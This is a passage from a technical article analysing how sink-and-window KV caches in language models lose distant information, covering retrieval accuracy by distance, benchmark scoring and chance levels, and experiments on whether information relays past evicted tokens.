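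Accuracy also fell with distance, mostly between 80 and 100 lines. The three larger caches lost only 4 to 7 points between 20 and 80 lines, but 16, 26 and 33 points, in order of cache size, over the next 20 lines. The edge of the cache cannot have caused this drop, because the answer was still well inside all three windows at 100 lines and the drop came at the same distance in each.

Beyond that drop, accuracy partly recovered in some cases. With the 4+4092 cache, it rose from 61.60 percent at 100 lines to 68.20 percent at 150, and with the 4+8188 cache, from 50.10 percent at 100 lines to 62.75 percent at 200. Both gains are several times the standard error.

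Xiao and colleagues attribute the zeros to the removal of the answer from the cache. For the errors made while the answer is still in the cache, they say only that current models do not make full use of their context, and they cite Liu and colleagues (2023). *Lost in the Middle* reported that models use information at the beginning and end of an input better than information in the middle. Some of the StreamEval results fit this pattern. In the 4+4092 cache, accuracy was higher for an answer 150 lines back, near the far end of the window, than for one 100 lines back, near the middle. But in the 4+16380 cache, accuracy was lower for an answer 600 lines back than at any shorter distance, although that answer is proportionally just as near the far end. Xiao and colleagues do not discuss the sudden drop at 100 lines or why a larger cache made nearby answers harder to find.

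The most helpful comparison, a run of the same questions with a complete cache, is missing. Llama-2-7B-32K-Instruct can process 23,000 tokens with full attention, so this run would have shown how much of the loss was due to the model itself. Ning, Zhao and colleagues (2024) provide a partial substitute in *Inf-MLLM*. They varied the distance between question and answer on 300 line-retrieval prompts with LLaMA-2-7B-32K, the closely related base model. StreamingLLM's accuracy dropped below 50 percent, while another fixed-size cache, which retained older tokens based on the attention they received, stayed close to 100. The base model could evidently find the right line among many similar ones, at least in this test. The StreamEval results may therefore depend partly on its set-up, such as the repeated questions within the stream.

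Nobody outside the original team can easily check this, because as of April 2025 the public code repository of Xiao and colleagues still listed the StreamEval data and evaluation code as unreleased.

The table shows a trade-off in choosing a cache size. Only with the largest cache could the model answer questions about text 400 lines back, and it got fewer than half of them right. At every distance up to 80 lines, the model was less accurate with that cache than with any of the other three.

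### What happens when the cache keeps different text

In another experiment, Xiao and colleagues kept the cache size constant and changed only which tokens it held. They tested Llama-2-7B-chat on LongBench, a collection of tasks on long documents. The benchmark's standard procedure for this model shortens a long input to 3,500 tokens by keeping only the first 1,750 and the last 1,750. They compared this with two caches that also held 3,500 tokens. One kept the first 4 tokens and the most recent 3,496 (4+3496), and the other kept the first 1,750 and the most recent 1,750 (1750+1750).

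| Task | Middle cut out | 4+3496 | 1750+1750 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NarrativeQA (questions on one document) | 18.7 | 11.6 | 18.2 |
| Qasper (questions on one document) | 19.2 | 16.9 | 19.7 |
| HotpotQA (questions on several documents) | 25.4 | 21.6 | 24.9 |
| 2WikiMQA (questions on several documents) | 32.8 | 28.2 | 32.0 |
| GovReport (summaries) | 27.3 | 23.9 | 26.3 |
| MultiNews (summaries) | 25.8 | 25.5 | 25.9 |
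| Average | 24.9 | 21.3 | 24.5 |

The 4+3496 cache scored lowest on all six tasks, though only slightly so on MultiNews. On NarrativeQA its score fell by more than a third. The 1750+1750 cache scored almost as high on average as the standard procedure. Xiao and colleagues think the 4+3496 cache did worse because it had lost important information from the beginning of the prompt. Both caches were the same size, so the difference must come from which part of the text they kept.

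In the 1750+1750 cache, most of the "sink" tokens are kept for their content, since four are enough to keep the model stable. This works for a document with important material at the beginning. In a conversation that has gone on for days, the first 1,750 tokens may be about something long settled, yet they would permanently occupy half of the cache. The model had also read the middle of the text before losing it, which could have given this cache an advantage over the standard procedure, but no benefit is visible in the scores.

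In the repository's FAQ, Xiao and colleagues write that a model using StreamingLLM might summarise only the final paragraphs of a book it is given. They recommend the method for uses such as a daily assistant that answers from recent conversation, and advise against it for summarising long documents or answering questions about them.

### Tests with newer models

StreamEval's results date from 2023, and the version that varied the distance used only one model. Nadali and colleagues tested the same kind of cache in May 2026 on a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They divided 128K tokens of book text into 512 chunks of 256 tokens and hid a sentence that assigned a random five-digit "magic number" to an unusual word. After the last chunk, they asked the model for the number.

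With a 4+1020 cache, the model answered correctly in all three trials when the sentence was one chunk back. It failed all three trials at each of the longer distances of 31, 255 and 511 chunks (roughly 8,000, 65,000 and 131,000 tokens). When the same model kept its entire cache, it succeeded in 11 of 12 trials across the four distances, so the questions were not too hard for it.

With only three trials per distance, a model with a true success rate of 60 percent would still fail all three about 6 percent of the time. The nine failures together make a success rate above roughly 28 percent unlikely, provided that the rate is the same at all three distances. The main reason to trust the result is that it agrees with StreamEval, where each zero is based on far more answers.

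The window holds about four chunks, but Nadali and colleagues also tested no distances between one chunk and 31. Their results fit either a sharp cut-off at the edge of the window or a gradual decline over the next few thousand tokens. DeLise and Cromelin (2026), in *Thinking Outside the Box*, moved a secret code past the edge of a 512-token window one token at a time and found that some models could still identify it just beyond the edge.

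Nadali and colleagues also left out StreamingLLM's renumbering of positions, which they could do because the whole text fitted within the model's training length. Renumbering changes only the distances to the sink tokens, so leaving it out probably made little difference to retrieval within the window.

Cao and colleagues used many more trials, with 500 examples at each distance. Their cache held 2,048 tokens, four of them sinks, and the model had to recall which of four options the text had linked to a given item. It was right 97 to 98 percent of the time when the answer was inside the cache, but only 26 percent when the answer was twice the cache's length back, which is no better than guessing. With only four options, even partial knowledge of the answer could have raised the score.

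Doubling the cache size raised accuracy at the same distance from 26 to 91 percent. Changing the number of sink tokens barely changed accuracy, which was 25 or 26 percent with zero, one, four or eight of them. More sinks did improve perplexity, but only a longer recent window let the model retrieve from further back.

In a related task, the model had to choose one of three actions based on earlier evidence. Accuracy was 93 percent when the evidence was half a cache length back, 83 percent at one cache length and 36 percent at two. Guessing would give 33 percent. The figure at one cache length is hard to interpret, because a window of 2,044 recent tokens should already have lost a token 2,048 places back. The results also call for caution because Cao and colleagues describe the model only as a pretrained causal decoder, and their summary table lists half a cache length as the longest distance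 with at least 75 percent accuracy on this task, although they report 83 percent at a full cache length.

Several other studies tested retrieval with the answer at varying places in the input and reported average accuracy, which makes a sharp cut-off look like a gradual decline. If a cache keeps the last half of a text and the answers are spread evenly, the model can find at most half of them. *SparPR* (2026) reports such averages for StreamingLLM on prompts of 8,000 tokens. Accuracy was 48.5 percent when the cache kept half of the tokens, 20.8 percent when it kept 30 percent, and 2 percent when it kept a tenth. The last two figures are lower than an even spread would give, presumably because few of the answers were close to the end.

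*Mixture of Attention Spans* (2024) measures the longest input on which a model still retrieves at least 90 percent of the answers. For Vicuna-7B with StreamingLLM, this length never exceeded the cache size by more than 2,000 tokens. A simple calculation gives a similar result. If the answers are spread evenly and the model makes no mistakes within its window, accuracy stays above 90 percent until the input is about 11 percent longer than the window, or about 900 tokens longer for a window of 8,000.

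The limit also appears in small models from the Llama 3.2 family. In the LongEval tests reported in *DAM* (2025), the 1-billion-parameter model kept high accuracy up to 33,000 tokens with full attention, but with StreamingLLM its accuracy began to decline at around 6,000. With the 3-billion-parameter model, StreamingLLM fell behind full attention somewhere between 3,000 and 7,000 tokens.

*AnchorKV* (2026) separates the results by position, so the cut-off is visible again. The study hid a string of digits at ten depths in inputs of various lengths and ran ten trials for each combination of depth and length. With the cache limited to a fifth or a tenth of its full size, the eviction methods in the comparison recovered every string within the recent window and almost none elsewhere.

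## Why some tests show the loss and others do not

With a cache of only 64 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B loses less than one point on the average of six standard benchmarks, but its score on a set of retrieval tests falls from 98.9 to 2.2 percent. Jolicoeur-Martineau, Cameron and colleagues (2026) report both results in *Sliding-Window Beats Linear Attention*. They gave trained models sink-and-window caches of 64, 128, 256 or 512 tokens, including 4 sinks. They mainly wanted to compare this scheme with models that replace the cache with a fixed-size summary, but their results also show how much the apparent loss depends on the test.

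| Llama-3.1-8B, percent | 4+60 | 4+124 | 4+252 | 4+508 | Full attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six short benchmarks, average | 71.8 | not tested | not tested | not tested | 72.5 |
| HumanEval (writing code) | 11.0 | 28.0 | 36.6 | 36.0 | 34.8 |
| GSM8K (maths word problems) | 2.7 | 21.9 | 41.9 | 49.2 | 50.8 |
| LongBench (long documents) | 11.8 | 14.8 | 16.8 | 18.7 | 29.0 |
| LongBench-v2 (long documents, multiple choice) | 21.3 | 24.3 | 24.4 | 24.5 | 25.5 |
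| RULER (mostly retrieval) | 2.2 | 11.8 | 18.6 | 24.5 | 98.9 |

### Short questions

The six short benchmarks ask exam questions (MMLU), school science questions (ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge) and questions that need common sense (HellaSwag, PIQA and WinoGrande). The evaluator takes the answer option to which the model gives the highest probability, so the model doesn't write any text. The necessary facts are in the model's parameters, and many of the questions are only a few dozen tokens long.

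When a whole question fits in the cache, nothing is evicted and the result is the same as with full attention. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) mostly used windows of 2,000 tokens or more in *SWAA*, so they considered it unnecessary to run benchmarks with short questions. A 64-token cache is small enough to make some difference, especially on MMLU, where five example questions with answers come before the real one. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 65.4 to 60.6 percent on MMLU but lost at most 0.3 points on any of the other five benchmarks. Across ten models with 1.3 to 72 billion parameters, the loss was 2.8 to 6.2 points on MMLU and 0.3 to 1.2 points on the average of all six benchmarks.

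A very long stream can consist of short questions. In 2023, Xiao and colleagues joined all the questions and answers from the two ARC sets into one continuous text and had Llama-2 chat models answer each question as it came. The cache held 1,024 tokens, while full attention ran out of memory.

| Percent correct | One question at a time | Stream, sink-and-window cache | Stream, recent tokens only |
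|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, ARC-Easy | 71.25 | 71.34 | 3.58 |
| 7B, ARC-Challenge | 53.16 | 55.03 | 1.39 |
| 13B, ARC-Easy | 78.16 | 80.89 | 0.25 |
| 13B, ARC-Challenge | 63.31 | 65.61 | 0.34 |
| 70B, ARC-Easy | 91.29 | 91.37 | 0.12 |
| 70B, ARC-Challenge | 78.50 | 80.20 | 0.32 |

The experiment is a good test of stability, because the models produced random output without the sink tokens. But it can't detect forgetting, since no answer depends on an earlier question. The streamed scores are slightly higher than the others in all six comparisons, perhaps because the previous questions and answers still in the cache served as examples.

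### Worked solutions

In GSM8K, the model writes out a solution and must end with exactly the right number. The problem and solution together take up a few hundred tokens at most. With a 4+60 cache, the numbers in the problem leave the cache while the model is still calculating, which explains the score of 2.7 percent. A 4+508 cache holds the problem and the whole solution, though not all five worked examples at the start of the prompt, and Llama-3.1-8B almost regains its full score. HumanEval, where the model completes a short program from a description, needs even less cache. With 4+252, the score is higher than with full attention by about three of the test's 164 problems.

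Llama's recovery on GSM8K is not typical. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 75.6 percent with full attention to 41.7 percent with the 4+508 cache, and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct fell from 75.1 to 52.8 percent. Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues do not explain the difference. The Qwen models may write longer solutions, or they may rely more on the examples to give their answers in the required form.

In such tasks, the model's own output pushes the question out of the cache. *Hold Onto That Thought* (2025) points out that most studies of reduced caches used long prompts with short answers and so missed this case. *Semantic Integrity Matters* (2025) compared task types across several methods of shrinking the cache and found a similar order, in which performance held up well on questions about world knowledge and common sense but fell steeply on arithmetic and code. Almost any cache can therefore look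 good in a study that reports only knowledge and common-sense questions.

### Needle tests and RULER

Retrieval tests put the needed fact in the input itself, at a place that the model cannot predict. Hsieh, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *RULER*, built 13 such tasks in four groups:

- Eight needle tasks hide one or more facts of the form "One of the special magic numbers for long-context is: 12345". The filler is a few repeated sentences, essays or other needles. One version is essentially the line-retrieval task on which Xiao and colleagues modelled StreamEval.
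- One task scatters a chain of statements such as X2 = X1 through the text and asks for all the variables with a certain value.
- Two tasks ask for the most common words in a long list.
- Two tasks hide the paragraph that answers a question among unrelated paragraphs.

The question comes at the end, followed by the opening words of the answer, so the model only has to fill in the number. The evaluator checks whether the correct string appears in the output. Each task has 500 examples at each length, from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens.

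Hsieh and colleagues chose RULER's tasks so that most models would do well on them at 4,000 tokens, which makes the benchmark useful for testing caches. Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues ran it with texts of up to 16,000 tokens and without the two question-answering tasks, and Llama-3.1-8B scored 98.9 percent with full attention. When the model uses a smaller cache, almost every error must therefore come from that change.

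Even so, not every RULER task needs distant text. In one of the two word-counting tasks, the model names the three most frequent words in a list where frequency falls with the square of a word's rank. Filler replaces the top-ranked word, so the answer is the next three, which make up about 15, 7 and 4 percent of the list by the published formula. A few hundred tokens from any part of the text contain enough of these words to give a good idea of the answer. If all 11 tasks have equal weight, a perfect score on this one would add 9 points to the average. Some of the 4+508 cache's 24.5 percent may have come from this task, but Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues report only the average.

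### Why random placement hides the cut-off

Most needle tests place the fact at random and report an average, which blurs the sharp cut-off seen in StreamEval. To see by how much, suppose the text has $N$ tokens, the cache holds the last $w$ of them, and the model always finds a fact in the cache and never finds one outside it. Its accuracy at distance $d$ is then

$$A(d)=\begin{cases}1 & d\le w\\ 0 & d>w\end{cases}$$

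If every distance up to $N$ is equally likely, the expected score is the average of $A$ over all of them:

$$\frac1N\sum_{d=1}^{N}A(d)=\frac{w}{N}$$

For a cache of 512 tokens, this gives 50 percent at 1,024 tokens, 25 percent at 2,048 and 12.5 percent at 4,096.

Such an average cannot distinguish a sharp cut-off from a gradual decline. Suppose a second model's accuracy falls in a straight line from 100 percent at distance zero to zero at distance $2w$. Its accuracies add up to the same total as the first model's, so it also scores about $w/N$ on every text longer than $2w$. But if a user asked about something $1.5w$ tokens back, the second model would answer correctly a quarter of the time, while the first never would.

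Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues ran RULER's three single-needle tasks on Llama-3.1-8B. The first task hides a seven-digit number among repeated filler sentences. With full attention, the model found the number every time. The table shows the scores with smaller caches and, in brackets, the value of $w/N$. Here $w$ includes the four sinks, which changes the expected values by less than half a point.

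| Cache | 1K tokens | 2K tokens | 4K tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4+124 | 20.2 (12.5) | 15.0 (6.3) | 12.6 (3.1) |
| 4+252 | 34.8 (25.0) | 21.0 (12.5) | 14.6 (6.3) |
| 4+508 | 69.0 (50.0) | 33.6 (25.0) | 19.0 (12.5) |

The scores fall with length and rise with cache size, as the formula predicts, but all nine are higher than it predicts. The true surplus is somewhat larger than the table shows, because the question and the opening words of the answer also take up cache space. Chance can't explain the surplus, because a random guess at a seven-digit number is right about once in ten million attempts, and the standard error is about two points at most if each score comes from RULER's usual 500 examples.

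One possible reason some scores were higher than expected is that the texts were shorter than their nominal length. Something similar seems to have happened in the second task, which uses essays as filler. The 4+124 cache found the number in every text of nominally 512 tokens, although even placement would allow only about 25 percent. Those texts either contained little besides the needle or had it close to the end. But in the first task, shorter texts would increase the expected score by the same factor for every cache, so the surplus at 2K tokens would be about four times as large for the 4+508 cache as for the 4+124 cache. The actual surpluses were nearly equal, at 8.6 and 8.8 points.

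The surplus hardly depends on the cache, which suggests that the needles were placed unevenly. If the test put about 9 percent of them just before the question and spread the rest evenly, the expected score would be $0.09+0.91\,w/N$. This formula comes within about three points of eight of the nine scores, but at 1K tokens it gives 54.5 percent, and the reported score is 69.0. Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues do not report where the needles were, so this explanation is a guess.

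The third possibility is a relay, in which later tokens carry information from the needle after it has left the cache. A relay could account for the exception, where the surplus of 19 points corresponds to a reach of about 195 tokens beyond the cache. It fits less well as a general explanation. If the relay reached a fixed distance, the surplus would halve each time the text doubled in length, but with the 4+124 cache it rose slightly, from 7.7 points at 1K tokens to 9.5 at 4K. Testing for a relay requires controlling the position of the needle.

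### Scoring and chance

The formula assumed that the model scores zero when the fact has left the cache. This is nearly true for open answers such as a long number, but with four options a guess is right 25 percent of the time. If $p$ is the accuracy inside the cache and $g$ the chance of guessing correctly, the expected score becomes

$$p\,\frac{w}{N}+g\left(1-\frac{w}{N}\right)$$

If the cache holds one eighth of the text and the model makes no mistakes on that part, it scores 12.5 percent with open answers and 34.4 percent with four options, even though the same amount of text is missing from the cache in both cases.

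Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues summarise the short benchmarks by dividing the score with the small cache by the score with full attention. On MMLU, Llama-3.1-8B keeps 93 percent of its score, but a model that guessed every answer would keep 38 percent. Subtracting the 25 percent expected from guessing from both scores first is fairer, and leaves 88 percent. For the average of all six benchmarks, this correction makes little difference, and the model with the small cache still keeps about 98 percent of its score above guessing.

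LongBench-v2 shows the opposite problem. It has four options per question, and Llama-3.1-8B scored 25.5 percent with full attention, about the same as guessing. The model had almost nothing to lose, so its 24.5 percent with a 4+508 cache is not evidence that the cache works well. The same problem affects its results on BABILong, which hides statements such as "Mary travelled to the office" in the text of books and asks where Mary is. On 8,000-token texts, Llama-3.1-8B scored 10.1 percent both with full attention and with the 4+60 cache. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which could do the task, dropped from 72.6 to 43.3 percent. Much of the remaining score probably comes from guessing, since many of the questions have only a few plausible answers.

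Yu and colleagues tested one cache, with 10 sink tokens and a window of the 2,000 most recent tokens, on three long benchmarks. They used two versions of Qwen3-4B, one that answers directly and one that writes out its reasoning first.

| Percent correct | Direct, full attention | Direct, small cache | Reasoning, full attention | Reasoning, small cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongBench-v2 | 35.2 | 25.8 | 34.6 | 7.7 |
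| LongMemEval (questions about past chats) | 62.0 | 15.6 | 73.0 | 16.0 |
| RULER, several needles | 92.8 | 0.0 | 85.6 | 0.0 |

On LongBench-v2, the direct version fell to the level of guessing, while the reasoning version fell far below it. A model can only score by guessing if it gives a valid answer. The reasoning version probably often failed to give one, perhaps because its own reasoning had pushed the question out of the cache.

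The zeros in the last row also depend on the scoring. The texts were 128,000 tokens long, and the recent window held about 1/64 of each. In RULER's standard version of this task, the model must find four numbers. Hsieh and colleagues give partial credit for each number, which would make the expected score about 1.6 percent. Yu and colleagues required an exact match. If an exact match means finding all four numbers, and the numbers are spread evenly through the text, all four would be in the window only about once in 17 million texts.

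### What a report of retrieval distance should state

The most important figure is the number of tokens between the answer and the question. A position given as a percentage of the text is not enough, because an answer in the middle is about 2,000 tokens back in a 4,000-token text and about 64,000 tokens back in a 128,000-token text. Distances in lines are usable if the paper also gives the length of a line, as Xiao and colleagues do for StreamEval.

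Studies should also give the cache size in tokens, listing the sinks and the recent window separately. Some give it as a share of the input, such as 10 percent. A cache defined this way grows with the text, so its results do not carry over directly to a fixed-size cache on an endless stream.

The report should say how the test places the fact and show the results for each position. RULER does not do this, and Hsieh and colleagues list the lack of position control among its limitations. Inspect Evals' *Needle in a Haystack (NIAH)*, a ready-made version of the needle test, varies the needle's depth and the text's length separately. The distances tested should be closely spaced around $w$ to find the edge of a cache.

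Readers also need to know the form of the answer, the chance level, whether partial answers count, and how the same model scores on the same questions with full attention.

A score of zero is stronger evidence of loss when it comes from more trials. If a model fails all ten trials at some distance, its true success rate could still be as high as 26 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. If it fails all of 500 trials, that upper limit drops to 0.6 percent.

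## Whether information survives after its tokens leave the cache

Eviction deletes a token's own keys and values, but by then many later tokens have already attended to them. Suppose a user writes "The door code is 7319. Please don't share it." While the model processes "it", some attention heads probably attend to "7319", and part of what they retrieve enters the vector for "it". The deeper layers compute the keys and values of "it" from that vector. If "7319" then leaves the cache while "it" stays, a trace of the number may remain, and any token that attends to "it" can pick up the trace and pass it on. Relay means that information from an evicted token survives in this way in the cached states of later ones. *Sliding Window Attention Training for Efficient Large Language Models* (Fu, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses the name "residual tokens" for tokens that the model can no longer attend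 to but that still influence it through relay.

A recomputed window keeps no earlier states, so it cannot relay information from tokens that have left the window. Comparing it with a sink-and-window cache on the same text therefore shows how much this relay contributes. Xiao and colleagues found nearly the same perplexity for the two on books, but remembering a single detail, such as a door code, would hardly affect perplexity, so measuring the relay requires a retrieval test.

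### The longest possible relay

Information can move from one token to another only through attention. Suppose each token attends to the $W$ most recent tokens, including itself. One layer can then carry information forward by at most $W-1$ positions, and the next layer can carry the result another $W-1$. DeLise and Cromelin write $R_l$ for the greatest distance after $l$ layers:

$$R_0=0,\qquad R_{l+1}=R_l+(W-1),\qquad\text{so}\qquad R_L=L(W-1)$$

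Fu and colleagues illustrate this with two layers and a window of three tokens. In the first layer, token 3 attends to token 1. In the second, token 5 attends to token 3 and so receives information from token 1, which is outside token 5's window. Information can come from at most $2\times 2=4$ positions back. With 32 layers and a window of 4,096 tokens, as in Mistral 7B, the limit is 131,040 positions. In a sink-and-window cache, $W$ is the size of the recent window, because the sink tokens can't hold information from later text.

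The limit exists because every hop also moves the information up a layer. If "it" attends to the door code in layer 10, a trace of the code appears in the keys and values of "it" only from layer 11 upwards, and other tokens can get it only from those layers. First-layer keys and values come from each token's own embedding, so they contain no trace of other tokens. After the last layer, the information can't be passed on any further unless the model writes it out. If the model repeats the door code in a reply, the code re-enters at the first layer as new text.

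Some researchers treat the theoretical limit as the working range. *Scaling Context Requires Rethinking Attention* (2025) describes a 12-layer model with windows of 32 tokens as having an "effective context window" of 384. A caching method in *Near-Oracle KV Selection via Pre-hoc Sparsity for Long-Context Inference* (2026) even narrows the window in the deeper layers, on the assumption that the lower ones have already carried the early content forward. *π-Attention* (2025) points out that layers that use capacity to transport information have less left for transforming it.

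### Xiao's argument that the useful reach is far shorter

Guangxuan Xiao, StreamingLLM's first author, argued in 2025 that very little information travels that far. According to the summary of MIT Han Lab's *Why Stacking Sliding Windows Can't See Very Far*, the useful reach grows with $W$ but not with the number of layers. The steps of the argument appear in *what i've been reading* (2025), a set of reading notes, and in *LT2* (2026), a paper on models that run the same layers several times.

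The first version of the calculation assumes that every token divides its attention equally among the $W$ tokens in its window, and that each layer replaces a token's vector with the resulting average. Let $P_l(d)$ be the share of influence that a token $d$ positions back has after $l$ layers. Then

$$P_l(d)=\frac1W\sum_{j=0}^{W-1}P_{l-1}(d-j)$$

In this model, information follows a random walk, moving 0 to $W-1$ positions at each layer, with a mean of $(W-1)/2$ and a variance of $(W^2-1)/12$ per step. When the number of layers $L$ is large, the total distances form a bell curve with a standard deviation of about $0.29\,W\sqrt L$. The reading notes take two standard deviations, $0.58\,W\sqrt L$, as the effective range. For $W=4096$ and $L=32$, this is about 13,400 tokens, a tenth of the theoretical limit.

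But $0.58\,W\sqrt L$ is the half-width of the curve, not a distance from the newest token. The centre of the curve lies $L(W-1)/2$ positions back, or 65,520 in this example. About 95 percent of the influence would come from text between 52,000 and 79,000 tokens back, and almost none from the newest token. No working language model behaves like this. The calculation does show that influence is diluted, since even at the centre of the curve a single token supplies only about one part in 17,000 of the total.

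The second version adds residual connections. A transformer layer doesn't replace a token's vector but adds its attention output to the vector already there. Xiao's argument treats this as a weighted average in which the old vector keeps a share $a$:

$$h_t^{(l)}=a\,h_t^{(l-1)}+(1-a)\,\mathrm{Attn}\big(h^{(l-1)}\big)_t$$

*LT2* gives 0.9 to 0.99 as typical values of $a$ in trained models. Information from $d$ tokens back needs at least $d/W$ hops, and each hop multiplies it by $1-a$, which gives the bound

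$$P_L(d)\le C\,(1-a)^{d/W}$$

With $a=0.95$, influence falls by a factor of 20 with each additional window of distance. If influence below 1 percent no longer matters, the useful reach is $W\ln 100/\ln 20\approx 1.54\,W$, or about 6,300 tokens for a window of 4,096. *Stacking SWA Notes*, another reader's summary, stresses that the right threshold depends on the task. With a threshold of 0.1 percent, the reach would be about 9,400 tokens.

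| Quantity | Formula | $W=4096$, $L=32$, $a=0.95$ |
|---|---|---|
| Longest possible relay | $L(W-1)$ | 131,040 tokens |
| Uniform averaging without residuals: centre of the curve | $L(W-1)/2$ | 65,520 tokens |
| Uniform averaging without residuals: two standard deviations | $0.58\,W\sqrt L$ | 13,400 tokens |
| With residuals: distance at which $(1-a)^{d/W}$ is 1 percent | $W\ln 100/\ln\frac{1}{1-a}$ | 6,300 tokens |
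| With residuals: average distance over all paths | $L(1-a)(W-1)/2$ | 3,300 tokens |

The number of layers does not appear in the formula for the 1 percent distance, and *LT2* concludes that extra layers do not extend the reach, but this doesn't follow from the model. The factor $(1-a)^k$ is a bound for $k$ hops in $k$ particular layers, but the hops can happen in any of the layers. In a 32-layer model, there are 496 ways to choose the layers for two hops. The constant $C$ has to account for all of these, so it grows with the number of layers, $L$.

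Counting every path gives a binomial distribution with an average of $L(1-a)=1.6$ hops. If attention is uniform within the window, 32 percent of the influence on the final state comes from beyond one window, 16 percent from beyond 1.54 windows and just under 1 percent from beyond three. A token one and a half windows back has a little more than half the influence of a token half a window back, whereas under the exponential formula it would have a twentieth. Depth does help, since the average distance in the last row of the table doubles if the number of layers doubles. But Xiao's practical conclusion still holds for a model of this depth, because the relay covers a few windows rather than 32.

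*Effective Distillation to Hybrid xLSTM Architectures* (2026) cites Xiao for a milder claim, that reach grows with depth but less than proportionally. It compares this with deep image-recognition networks, where each output also depends mainly on a small part of the image area that could in theory affect it.

### What the argument leaves out

Trained attention is rarely uniform. Fu and colleagues give an example with five scores (1.5, 5.0, 2.4, 0.5 and 1.3), for which the softmax puts 88 percent of the weight on the second token. A head that picks out the door code in this way copies it almost undiluted, so a hop loses far less of it than an average over 4,096 tokens would. Fu and colleagues conclude that the information in the other four tokens is lost, because they get almost no weight, and replace the softmax with a function that scores each token separately. One would therefore expect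 a relay through softmax attention to preserve a few conspicuous items well and most of the text badly.

The share $a$ is also a crude summary, and *LT2* calls the weighted average a "tractable proxy". A token's vector has thousands of dimensions. If few other components write in a given direction, later layers might read a faint signal there quite reliably, even though it is a tiny part of the vector. An influence of 1 percent is therefore a poor guide to the chance of a correct answer.

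The argument also leaves out the effect of training. A model trained with full attention can always look back at the original token, so it gains little by copying that token's information into later ones. A model trained with short windows loses the information unless it passes it along. Fu and colleagues compared two similar models trained on texts of 1,024 tokens, one with full attention and one with a window of 128. When both had to use a 128-token window on web texts of 16,384 tokens, the average loss was 3.24 for the first model and 3.01 for the second. On books it was 5.13 and 4.77. Relay may account for some of this advantage, but the second model had also learned to work without the first tokens in view, and the test measured prediction, not retrieval.

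Training with windows doesn't guarantee good recall. In *Short window attention enables long-term memorization*, Cabannes, Beck and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model with a 128-token window in all 24 layers, and it did poorly on RULER's needle tests. By their count, the model could reach back at most 3,072 tokens. It would have missed any needle further away however well it relayed information between layers, so a poor average over long texts is little evidence of how well it retrieves within 3,072 tokens.

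### Three experiments with a secret code

DeLise and Cromelin tested relay directly in August 2026, using five models without further training: Qwen2.5 with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters, Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model from Meta. The cache held the 512 most recent tokens and no sink tokens. Muse Glimmer normally combines windowed and full-attention layers, and the researchers cut the cache to 512 tokens in both.

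Each prompt contained a secret code, neutral filler and a question about the code. The researchers compared the probabilities the model gave to four possible codes, which the prompt did not list, and counted the answer as correct if the right code had the highest probability. Random guessing would be correct 25 percent of the time. One control recomputed the last 512 tokens from scratch, so that no information could be relayed from earlier tokens. The other gave the model the whole prompt with its normal attention, to test whether it could do the task at all.

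An offset gives the position of the code relative to the last 512 tokens. At offset 0, the code is the first of those tokens. At +1, it lies just outside them, but the final token can still read it because the system evicts the oldest entry only after processing the new one. At +2, the final token can't read the code directly, so a correct answer that isn't a guess must come through a relay.

In the first experiment, the prompt introduced the code with "The secret code is:". At offset +1, all five models answered correctly every time with the rolling cache, while accuracy with the recomputed window averaged 24.4 percent. At +2, the models' accuracy diverged. The second experiment used a longer introduction, "The secret code is defined by the following identifier:", and tested offsets up to +10. In both experiments, accuracy with the whole prompt stayed near 100 percent. The table gives the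 percentage of correct answers with the rolling cache; each figure is based on 100 trials.

| Model | Short introduction, offset +2 | Long introduction, offset +2 | Long introduction, offset +10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 32 | 30 | near chance |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 47 | 35 | near chance |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82 | 79 | 56 |
| Mistral 7B | 97 | 95 | 89 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 100 | 98 | 96 |

The standard error near chance is about four points, so the smallest model's 32 percent could reflect guessing. The other four figures in the first column are well above chance.

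The longer introduction also revealed a milder form of relay, in which the code was still in the cache but the words identifying it as the secret were not. At offset 0, the models averaged 95.8 percent with the rolling cache and 40.2 percent with the recomputed window. Both held the code without those words, but in the rolling cache the model had computed the code's keys and values while the words were still visible. All five models benefited, so this milder form seems to be the more dependable one. In a long conversation, it would help with a sentence such as "she agreed" after the woman's name has left the cache.

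The figures at offset +2 have limited relevance to a long stream. The question, "What is the secret code?" followed by "Answer:", is roughly ten tokens long, and at +2 only the last of them could not attend to the code. The model could have found the code while reading the question and then only needed to pass it to the final token. In a real stream, the fact leaves the cache long before anyone asks about it. Offset +10 is a harder test because the model reads most of the question after losing direct access to the code. Mistral and Muse Glimmer still did well there.

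The third experiment moved the code much further away. The prompt began with 128 tokens of filler and an instruction that the secret would be the value right after a certain marker, such as "<Q3>". The marker and the code followed after a gap of 32 to 1,024 tokens. More filler then put the code at an offset between −32 and +256. DeLise and Cromelin ran 100 trials for each of the 42 combinations of gap and offset. At the positive offsets, the code had left the cache before the model processed any of the question.

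When the code was still in the cache, Mistral and Muse Glimmer stayed highly accurate even at gaps of 512 tokens or more, while the other three models declined. Once the code had been evicted (offsets of +32 and above), Muse Glimmer averaged 95.4 percent accuracy and Mistral 54.2 percent at gaps below 512 tokens. At longer gaps, their averages fell to 62.9 and 39.9 percent, and the other three models were close to chance. Accuracy with the recomputed window was generally near chance whenever the code lay outside it.

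Each average in the hardest region covers 1,200 trials, so chance can't explain Mistral's 39.9 percent. If a model guesses among the four codes whenever it fails to retrieve the answer, Muse Glimmer retrieved it in about half of these trials and Mistral in a fifth. It is less certain that the models also retained the instruction across the gap, because a marker and a code stand out from neutral filler and a model might retain them even if it had lost the instruction.

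Even in this experiment, the code was never more than 768 tokens, or one and a half windows, from the end of the prompt. For a 32-layer model such as Llama 3.1 8B, $L(W-1)$ is 16,352 tokens with this cache, so the test covered less than 5 percent of the theoretical range. The maximum distance was also just under the 1.54 windows that Xiao's formula gives for $a=0.95$. The results show that relay exists but don't contradict the claim that it fades within a few windows.

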